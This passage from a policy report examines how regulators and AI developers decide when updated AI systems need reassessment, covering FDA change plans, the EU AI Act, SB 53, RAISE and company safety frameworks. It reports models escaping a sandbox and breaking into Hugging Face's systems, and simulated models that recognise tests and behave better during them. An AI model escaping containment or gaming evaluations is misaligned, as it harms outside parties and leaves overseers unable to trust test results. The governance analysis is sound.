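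The FDA recommends testing on data that developers cannot see while they build the model. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This comparison would catch small declines that add up, as in the earlier hiring example.

### When an update fails or falls outside the plan

If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the FDA recommends that the company record the failure and not release the update. The company may repeat the test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty file that corrupted the results.

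A company can also break the plan by making a planned change in a way the plan doesn't allow. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company plans to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but then has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer in each case) from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission even though the plan listed the retraining. Releasing a significant change that departs from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

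The ordinary rules apply to changes that the plan does not mention. A cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change in intended use. The word "could" means that the company cannot wait to see whether the change harms patients. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the approval, with some exceptions.

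The manufacturer makes the initial decision on whether a software change to a cleared device needs a new submission, using a series of questions in separate FDA guidance from 2017. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or to bring the device back to its cleared specification, usually only needs to be recorded in the company's files. A new submission is likely to be needed if the change introduces a risk of significant harm that the cleared device did not already control, alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects the device's clinical performance. A US device maker therefore has some of the same discretion as a European provider deciding whether a change is substantial. An approved change plan reduces that discretion for the changes it covers, because the FDA has already agreed to the criteria.

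### Three updates to an eye-disease detector

Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears. The FDA has authorised a plan for retraining the model every year on new photographs from the same types of camera. The company tests each version on a fixed set of patients, 1,000 of whom have the disease: 300 aged under 50, 400 aged 50 to 69, and 300 aged 70 or over. An update must meet these criteria:

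- Overall sensitivity is at least 90%.
- Specificity is at least 85%.
- Sensitivity in each age group is no more than 2 percentage points below that of the authorised version.

| Version | Overall sensitivity | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70 and over | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 92.0% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 88% | – |
| Update A | 92.8% | 94% | 94% | 90% | 88% | Released under the plan |
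| Update B | 93.2% | 96% | 95% | 88% | 87% | Not released |
| Update C | 92.8% | 94% | 94% | 90% | 88% | New submission, because it also detects glaucoma |

Update A misses 72 of the 1,000 patients with the disease, compared with 80 for the authorised version. It is slightly worse for the oldest patients, but within the limit. The company releases it, updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and files the test results.

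Update B has the highest overall sensitivity but fails because of its results for the 300 oldest patients. It misses 36 of them, compared with 27 for the authorised version, so sensitivity in this group falls by 3 percentage points. If the company had compared it only with Update A, the fall would have been exactly 2 points and the update would have passed. Update B would have found four more patients per 1,000 than Update A, but the company and the FDA had already decided not to accept a fall this large for older patients in exchange for better results for younger ones. The company keeps Update A in use and trains another version.

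In Update C, the company leaves the diabetic eye disease results unchanged and adds glaucoma detection from the same photographs. Even if the software detects glaucoma with 94% sensitivity, the company must apply again because the FDA has never considered this new purpose. The FDA reaches the same conclusion in an example about software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays. When the maker adds a function to detect collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission even though the new function is as accurate as the old one.

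### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices do not have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 such devices that the agency cleared or approved in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. Of those 28 devices, 15 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US companies made 17 of them.

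The FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, so most of these companies were probably working from the draft. The low share may reflect unfamiliarity, difficulty in writing a plan, or a lack of interest in updating the product. The figures do not show how many companies later released updates under their plans or how much freedom the plans gave them. That freedom matters more for safety than the number of plans in each specialty.

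Fibresolve is a system for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the maker retrained Fibresolve under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the maker had to check that the new version was not inferior to the old one in patient subgroups before releasing it. The plan is narrow because the diagnosis and the targets stay the same while the model improves.

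### Planned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

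Read literally, the article covers only systems that learn while in use. Providers that retrain a model by hand and then release it must rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which also excludes planned changes, so the result should usually be the same. The FDA's guidance explicitly covers both kinds of update.

The Act gives providers much less guidance on writing the plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the planned changes must be. The Act also has no equivalent of the FDA's modification protocol, which includes separate test data and an instruction not to release a failed update. Providers could adopt these features, but the Act does not require them to.

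AI in medical devices is also subject to EU device law, which uses a different concept of significant change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification", so a manufacturer that has planned a change under the AI Act may still have to raise it with its notified body under device law. The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation would reduce this mismatch by adding change plans to device law. Other countries may also adopt change plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

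### The precedent in medicines

Drug regulators were approving planned changes before device regulators did. A drug company may want to move production to another factory or replace a piece of equipment, and it must show that the drug stays the same. ICH Q12, a guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in 2019, describes a "post-approval change management protocol" for this, which has two steps:

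1. The company sends the regulator a description of the change, its risks, the studies it will carry out and the results it must achieve. The regulator approves this protocol.
2. The company carries out the studies. If the results meet the criteria, it reports them in the way the protocol specifies, which is usually quicker than the normal procedure. If they do not, it cannot use the protocol to make the change.

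The FDA calls its own version a comparability protocol, and US rules provided for these before ICH Q12 existed.

The drug precedent supports the idea that a regulator can judge a change before the company makes it. It gives less support for leaving the regulator out afterwards, because a drug company normally still reports the result of each change, whereas a device maker that follows its plan makes no new submission. The FDA recommends that the device maker summarise past changes when it next applies for something else, which could be years later.

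Drugs are also easier than AI models to compare before and after a change. A laboratory can check whether a tablet from the new factory has the same chemical content and dissolves at the same rate. But a retrained model can match the old one's average performance and still make new mistakes with kinds of patients who are rare in the test data. A plan for an AI system therefore needs better tests and more monitoring after release than the pharmaceutical precedent might suggest.

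### Plans drawn too broadly

A company has an incentive to write a plan that covers any change it might want to make. A plan to "retrain the model as necessary to maintain performance", for example, would leave it free to change the data, the architecture and the balance of errors between patient groups. If regulators accepted such plans, a single approval could cover several products that no one outside the company had examined.

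The FDA can prevent this by refusing the plan. It reviews every proposed change as part of the application and can ask the company to revise the plan. If they cannot agree, the company can withdraw the plan, and the agency may then authorise the device without approving any future changes in advance. A broader plan also needs more evidence, because the company must show how it will test everything the plan allows.

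This protection is missing for most high-risk uses under the AI Act. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own product, so it also approves its own plan for future changes. It could write a vague plan, and nobody would reject it before the tool went on sale. An authority could later argue that the plan did not determine the change in advance, and the requirement for a detailed description would support that argument. But the authority would first have to open an investigation, perhaps years after the vendor released the update.

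The strongest argument for the medical-device approach is that an independent regulator has already judged the change and the test. That argument doesn't apply when the provider is the only judge. To get the same protection for hiring or credit systems, the EU would need outside review of the plan, or at least detailed rules on what a plan may contain. Reviewing plans would take less work than reviewing every update, but notified bodies would need the staff and expertise to do it.

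### Weak tests

A narrow plan is still unsafe if its test cannot detect a harmful change. In the eye-disease example, Update A passed after detecting the disease in 270 of the 300 oldest patients, three fewer than the authorised version. With 300 patients, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, which is larger than the 2-point limit. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces the uncertainty in the comparison but does not remove it.

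A harmful update could therefore pass by luck. Suppose a new version's true detection rate among older patients is 88%, 3 points below the authorised version's 91%. It would have about a one in three chance of passing, which requires finding at least 267 of the 300 older patients in the test. If the company trained three such versions and their results were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would pass and the company would release it in good faith.

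A stricter criterion would require statistical evidence that the true fall is within the limit. The FDA's patient-monitor example uses such a criterion: a retrained model must reduce false alarms while its sensitivity stays statistically within a set margin of the original's. Update A would probably also have failed under that rule, because 300 patients are too few to provide the evidence. The company would need many more older patients in its test set, and a regulator that wants meaningful limits for small groups has to accept that the data will be expensive or slow to collect.

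The approach also assumes that the same training procedure will keep producing acceptable models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) questions this, because a test of one trained version does not describe the next. It argues that the accuracy a provider declares for a retrained system should describe the training procedure as a whole. Neither the FDA's approach nor the AI Act explicitly requires a company to state how often retraining produces a version that fails. If six of a company's last ten attempts failed, a regulator should know that before approving a plan for annual retraining, and the company would already have the figure.

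Some developers now use a language model to grade another model's answers and choose which update to keep. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for these automated judges. If the judge misses the same errors as the model, an update can score better without being better for patients. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation whenever a judge has selected an update under a plan. It says the feasibility and benefits of its proposals still need testing, but it is sensible that the system that selects an update should not also provide the main evidence that the update is safe.

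### Changes that nobody could plan

Change plans cover only changes that the company can foresee when it applies, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee them. For example, a company can plan to retrain an image classifier on more images, but it can hardly specify what will happen when the supplier of its language model releases a new generation with different abilities.

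The FDA raised this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 discussion paper on which it took comments until 19 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering how to treat updates by outside model developers as well as the device maker's own changes. The options range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the update, with change plans in between. The FDA's paper proposes no change in policy.

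A plan could still help with a supplier's update if the device maker controls when it takes effect. The maker could keep using the old model, run the new one through the agreed tests and switch only if it passes. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the maker cannot promise to test a change before it reaches patients. A contract that guarantees access to the old version during testing would therefore be as important as the acceptance criteria.

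## Test general-purpose models when their capabilities or risks change

The supplier of the hiring tool's language model would struggle to write a change plan for it, because the model has no single use. The supplier can still test what the model can do and how much harm someone could cause with it. Supporters of capability-based testing want the supplier to repeat those tests whenever the model's capabilities or potential for harm may have changed.

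Their best argument is that a model's risk can rise while the model stays the same. Suppose a developer allows its model one minute of computing time per answer and finds that it cannot break into a well-defended network. A year later, customers can leave the same model working for ten hours with a web browser and a programming environment, and it may now succeed. The European rule on substantial modification might cover the new tools, but it would not cover a better prompting method that outsiders discover and share online. A rule based on capability and risk covers both.

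Reassessing general-purpose models only when their capabilities or risks change also saves work. Most updates, such as a friendlier tone or tidier formatting, don't make a model better at helping someone build a weapon. If every update required a full safety assessment, specialists would have less time to assess the ones that could make a model more dangerous.

As with substantial modification, a developer often can't tell whether a model needs testing without testing it. The rule therefore needs an easy-to-measure signal for when to run the expensive tests. Companies and governments have tried using computing power, elapsed time and quick automated tests, and they disagree about who should choose the signal.

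### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed set of triggers for reassessment. Developers of models with systemic risk can sign it to help show they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Signatories assess their models at two levels of detail.

The company runs light evaluations throughout the model's life, including during development. These can be automated and need not meet the code's full testing standards. The company decides when to run them, and can tie them to dates, stages of development, the computing power used in training, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools. It must justify its choices in its safety framework, which describes how it manages severe risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

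A full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria in its framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The company must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the EU market. It must do another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The code's examples are broad:

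- A condition has arisen that the company itself listed in its last report as one that would invalidate its reasoning.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing time per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways or building it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
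- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or researchers have found much better ones.

An accident with a competitor's model can therefore oblige a company to reconsider its own, which could not happen under the definition of substantial modification. In the first example, the company lists in advance the conditions that will require a new assessment, whereas a medical change plan lists the changes that will not.

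If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it can show that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

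The code does not define "materially", so two companies could make the same update and only one might re-assess its model. But the AI Office receives their reports and can question their judgement, a routine check that vendors of hiring tools do not face.

### When someone else modifies the model

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives it general abilities. Everything the original developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. This largely removes the need to decide whether an update creates a new model, and the duty to assess the model continues without restarting.

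A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a separate model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Regulators judge this case by case, but they generally presume a significant change if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* instead describes modifiers as becoming providers only above that threshold.

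The two versions differ on dangerous modifications that take little computation. Suppose the original developer used 6×10²⁵ calculations to train its model. A modifier would have to use more than 2×10²⁵ to cross the one-third threshold, which is twice the amount at which the AI Act presumes that an entire model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests may need only a tiny fraction of that. Case-by-case judgement could cover this person, but a strict one-third rule would not. The threshold works well for keeping ordinary customers out of the law, but it is a poor way to identify the modifications that raise the most risk.

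A hiring company that fine-tunes a language model on CVs would almost certainly stay below the threshold, though it would still be the provider of its hiring tool.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage because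 a model helps with weapons, commits a serious crime unsupervised or escapes control.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk and how it decides that a modification is substantial. The law does not define "substantially modified" or prescribe any test. A company could write that it treats a model as substantially modified only after a new pre-training run, then release major upgrades for a year without reporting on them. The state's attorney general could argue that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, but could not cite a numerical threshold in the statute.

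Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a heavily amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law. The part of the act with the triggers, the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it uses the phrase "substantially modified" and leaves developers to explain how they apply it.

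New York may settle the meaning of "substantially modified" sooner. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law, and it could use them to define which modifications count. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review definitions such as "frontier model" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the department can only make recommendations, and there is no definition of "substantially modified" for it to review.

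| | EU code and guidelines | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Market release, then any material change in the model, its use or its risks | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same as California |
| Regular updates | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | None for released models | None for released models |
| What the text sets out | Steps of a full assessment and examples of triggers | "Frontier model", "deploy" and "catastrophic risk" | Same as California |
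| What the developer decides | When to run light tests and, at first, which changes are material | Which modifications are substantial and which tests to run | Same as California, unless the state makes rules |
| Company that modifies another's model | Covered after a significant change, presumed above one-third of the original training compute | Apparently covered only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ calculations | Same as California |
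| Internal use | Light tests from development onwards | Summaries of any risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |

### The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The two states rely so heavily on company frameworks that the frameworks determine much of what the laws require. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and found that several companies had rewritten their triggers.

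Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also required an assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0, released in 2026, dropped the fourfold trigger, and Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead.

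Zhu classifies the change as a weakening, though the longest gap between assessments is still about six months. A large increase in compute no longer triggers an earlier assessment. Suppose Anthropic trains a model with five times the effective compute of the previous model, two months after its last assessment. The old policy required a new assessment at once, but under the timetable alone the company could wait up to four more months. However, the timetable is easier for outsiders to check, because only Anthropic can calculate its effective compute.

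Under a footnote in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, models that OpenAI derives from one below the "High" level of dangerous capability ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote covers fine-tuning, distillation (training a smaller model on the original's outputs) and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely). This exemption is reasonable for a compressed copy, which will rarely be more capable than the original, but less safe for fine-tuning, which can make a model much better at a particular task. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so the exemption may not last.

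Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels". One level used to cover models that had made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (for example, twice as fast), or that could do so. Version 3.0 removed the figure, now compares progress with "historical rates", and dropped the wording about models that could have this effect. Read literally, the new definition covers a model only after it has accelerated AI development, when a warning is much less useful. DeepMind also replaced a promise to update its safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) with a statement that it may do so if necessary.

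A new test has little value if a bad result doesn't change what the company does. All three companies now consider their competitors when deciding how to respond to a bad result. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its security. It now promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. DeepMind may consider how much its model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Each policy makes some sense for one company, since holding back a model achieves little if a rival releases an equivalent. Together, the policies could lower standards across the industry even if no company intends that.

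### How firm the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The team worked at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risk management, and took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, their reasoning and supporting quotations for each company on every criterion.

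Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and several members of the team had helped to design it. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lack many commitments that a competitor has already made.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This weakness matters most for re-testing, because a developer that has set no limit on risk can measure an increase without having to act on it.

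Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' written commitments, and a company may test more carefully than its framework requires. The grades are also becoming outdated. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced the policy that scored 34%.

Zhu studied those replacements. He collected every public version he could find of the same twelve companies' frameworks, then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. For each material change, he checked whether the company's own changelog or announcement would have told a reader about it. xAI published no such account for any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes:

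| Treatment in the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the subject but not the change or its direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

The paper's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the last two rows. The end of Anthropic's fourfold trigger belongs in the middle row because the company announced the new reporting timetable but did not say that it had dropped the old trigger.

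Across all twelve framework revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes brings the share down to just under half. Anthropic's revisions account for a large part of the total, but excluding them lowers the 75% figure only to 67%.

Companies were also less likely to say plainly that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. By the broad measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If only changes that the company never mentioned count as silent, the figures are 33% and 30%, so companies were about as likely to mention either kind of change.

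Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 changes and often disagreed with him about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. These disagreements moved the broad measure by a few points. The models agreed with him far more often about whether the company had mentioned the change at all.

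Both states require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company can meet that duty with a general explanation, without listing the promises it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A company could still relax its re-testing rule, but a regulator could notice without comparing two long documents.

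### Models that developers use before release

A developer may spend months using its best model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model before any customer sees it. In California and New York, the main duties apply when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A model that only employees use therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

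Both laws require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of these risks, but neither law sets a date or capability level at which the developer must carry out an assessment.

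The EU code applies earlier, because its light evaluations begin during development. The first full assessment, however, is not due until the company puts the model on the market.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally, one of them unreleased, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. The law treats a model's escape from control as a reportable incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can also count, but not if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar ones within days.

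The incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, so a first assessment at release may come too late. It is weaker evidence for requiring more tests, because OpenAI was already running a test when the models escaped. Secure test environments and a duty to report escapes would have been more relevant.

In line with that reasoning, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development and monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

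*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warning of a regulatory "moat". OpenAI can afford the staff and computing power for constant monitoring, but a smaller developer may not be able to. Kimura still accepts that such protections may be necessary. California could limit the problem by applying the new duties only to developers above its existing $500 million revenue threshold, although a small company's model could also escape.

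### Federal law and Amodei's proposals

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release or after an update. Cooley describes the California and New York laws as a state-led approach without federal legislation. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Congress was deadlocked and that the Trump administration had been trying to stop states from acting alone. OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory safety standards.

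In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out what such a law could contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

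The waiting period is the part that deals most directly with internal use. It would begin before the developer uses the model to develop its successor, whether or not the company sells the model. Evaluators would have time to look for problems before a flawed model could influence the design or training of the next one. Anthropic is trying a much shorter version, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

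David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. Amodei does have an interest, because Anthropic can afford assessments that might be too expensive for a smaller rival. A power to block training would also be especially valuable to any company with influence over the agency that held it. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give their competitors two or three months to catch up.

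A law that imposes a waiting period would also have to define "much stronger" and require every new model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, like those to the hiring tool.

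## Rely on monitoring and liability rather than assessment at release

The European rule, the medical change plan and capability testing all rest on the assumption that tests before release can show whether a system is acceptable. Two groups of critics doubt this. One wants developers to gather more evidence, and to keep gathering it for as long as the system is in use. The other wants fewer duties before release and would leave more to incident reports, enforcement and liability, meaning the legal duty to pay for harm. Both rely on monitoring, but the first group would require more of a hiring-tool vendor than the AI Act does, and the second would require less.

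### Assessment at a single moment

Both of the EU's assessment routes examine a system at one moment. A vendor checking its own hiring tool, or a notified body examining a face-recognition system, compares the documentation and test results as they stand that day with the law. Afterwards, different people apply for jobs, recruiters find new uses for the tool, and the software it connects to changes. Notified bodies audit their clients periodically, which helps, but most hiring tools have no notified body.

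AI agents, which plan a task and carry out its steps with little human involvement, make the problem worse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that rank CVs, book interviews through a calendar, chat with candidates and draft rejection emails. Such an agent adjusts its plan to the results it gets and may accumulate memories of earlier tasks. If an employer reorganises its HR database, the agent may start taking different steps even though the vendor has released no update.

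Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. They want the provider to first list all the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider could then watch for actions not on the list. The provider would still have to decide when expected adaptation becomes a substantial modification, and by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

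This is a good reason to gather evidence after release, but not to skip the first assessment, because a test that will be out of date in six months can still prevent the release of a bad product today.

### A claim with an expiry date

In place of a one-off certificate, deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a statistical claim that lapses. For the hiring tool, it might contain:

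1. A permitted failure rate: the tool makes the wrong decision on fewer than 5% of applications.
2. A confidence level: a tool that fails at the 5% limit or above has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the tests.
3. A mix of cases: for example, 70% of applications are for shop jobs and 30% for warehouse jobs, since the tool may be worse at one of them.
4. An exact configuration: the model version, prompts, connected tools, memory and resource limits, with a digital fingerprint that changes if any of them changes.
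5. An expiry date and a fallback: after 50,000 applications, or sooner if monitoring raises an alarm, recruiters read the CVs themselves until the tool passes again.

With these limits, the tool could fail at most 11 of 400 tests. That rate, 2.75%, is below 5% to allow for chance.

deVadoss objects that the AI Act never specifies how confident anyone should be that a system complies, or for how long. The objection is right about the level of confidence. It is only partly right about duration, because a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, though the hiring tool's self-assessment never expires.

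A vendor could cheat by declaring an easier mix of cases than its customers have. When deVadoss let vendors do this freely in a simulation of 500 deployments, 46% of systems over the failure limit passed, up from 0.2%. A heavy penalty for declaring a mix that differed from real use brought that share back to about 0.2%. All the paper's results come from simulations, so they show how the rules would work under stated assumptions, not how real vendors behave.

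Language models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. In another of the simulations, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognised every test, failed 60% less often during testing, and passed 74% of the time. When the auditor secretly chose which real cases to check and judged them afterwards, the system passed 0.2% of the time. Only a system in use has real cases to sample, so better tests before release would not remove this reason for monitoring.

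### What 300 clean tests can show

The statistics behind such a claim are simple when a system passes every test. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of cases. Its chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 0.99%, which supports a claim that the system fails less than about 1% of the time. A claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

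The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the evidence, and the true rate may be much lower. Good systems can also miss the standard. A tool that fails on 0.5% of applications has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tests without an error.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, that each one adds new information, and that whoever marks them notices every failure. If the vendor makes its 300 tests by rewording 30 CVs ten times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and 30 tests without a failure support a bound of only about 10%.

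### What remains after an update

Suppose 80% of the hiring tool's applicants send typed CVs and 20% send scanned ones. The vendor tests the tool on 240 typed and 60 scanned CVs, finds no errors, and then changes the tool.

| Situation | Clean tests that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 1.0% |
| New reader for scanned CVs, not yet tested | 240 | 21% |
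| New reader, after 60 clean tests on scanned CVs | 300 | 1.0% |
| Retrained ranking model, not yet tested | 0 | 100% |
| Retrained model, after 60 clean tests on the usual mix | 60 | 4.9% |

The 21% combines the failure limits for typed and scanned applications. The vendor's 240 tests on typed CVs still limit failures on typed applications to about 1.2%, but the new reader could in principle fail on every scanned application, and those are a fifth of the total. Sixty new tests provide the missing evidence on scanned applications. Retraining can change any applicant's score, so after retraining only the 60 new tests count.

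The old test results are a reason to be optimistic about the retrained model, but quantifying how much they count requires an assumption about how similar the two models are. For example, the vendor could count each old test as half a new one, but that weight would be a guess.

Reusing the 240 typed tests also depends on typed CVs never passing through the new reader. deVadoss is stricter, holding that the claim covers only the recorded configuration and that any change to it is a substantial modification. That would end most arguments about what counts as substantial, but even correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would count. A more workable rule would cancel the claim by default but let the vendor keep old results if it can show that the change could not have affected them.

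### Error budgets

Every assessment has some chance of approving a bad version, and a vendor that retrains monthly goes through 24 assessments in two years. An error budget limits the total risk of wrong approvals across all attempts. deVadoss simulated series of 24 attempts, with 400 tests per version. In these series, 70% of versions were good, with a failure rate of 2%, and the rest had a failure rate exactly at the 5% limit.

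| Rule for the permitted risk of a wrong approval | Series with at least one bad version approved | Good versions approved |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every attempt | 23% | 94% |
| Half as much at each new attempt | 1% | 21% |
| Spent on each attempt and partly earned back with each approval | 34% | 92% |

The halving rule is very safe, but after about 15 attempts it becomes so strict that almost no good version can pass with 400 tests. The earn-back rule lets more bad versions through over a long series, but they make up only about 3% of approvals. That rate might be tolerable for software that sorts routine applications, but even one wrong approval may be unacceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon. In that case, the regulator would need the halving rule and much larger tests.

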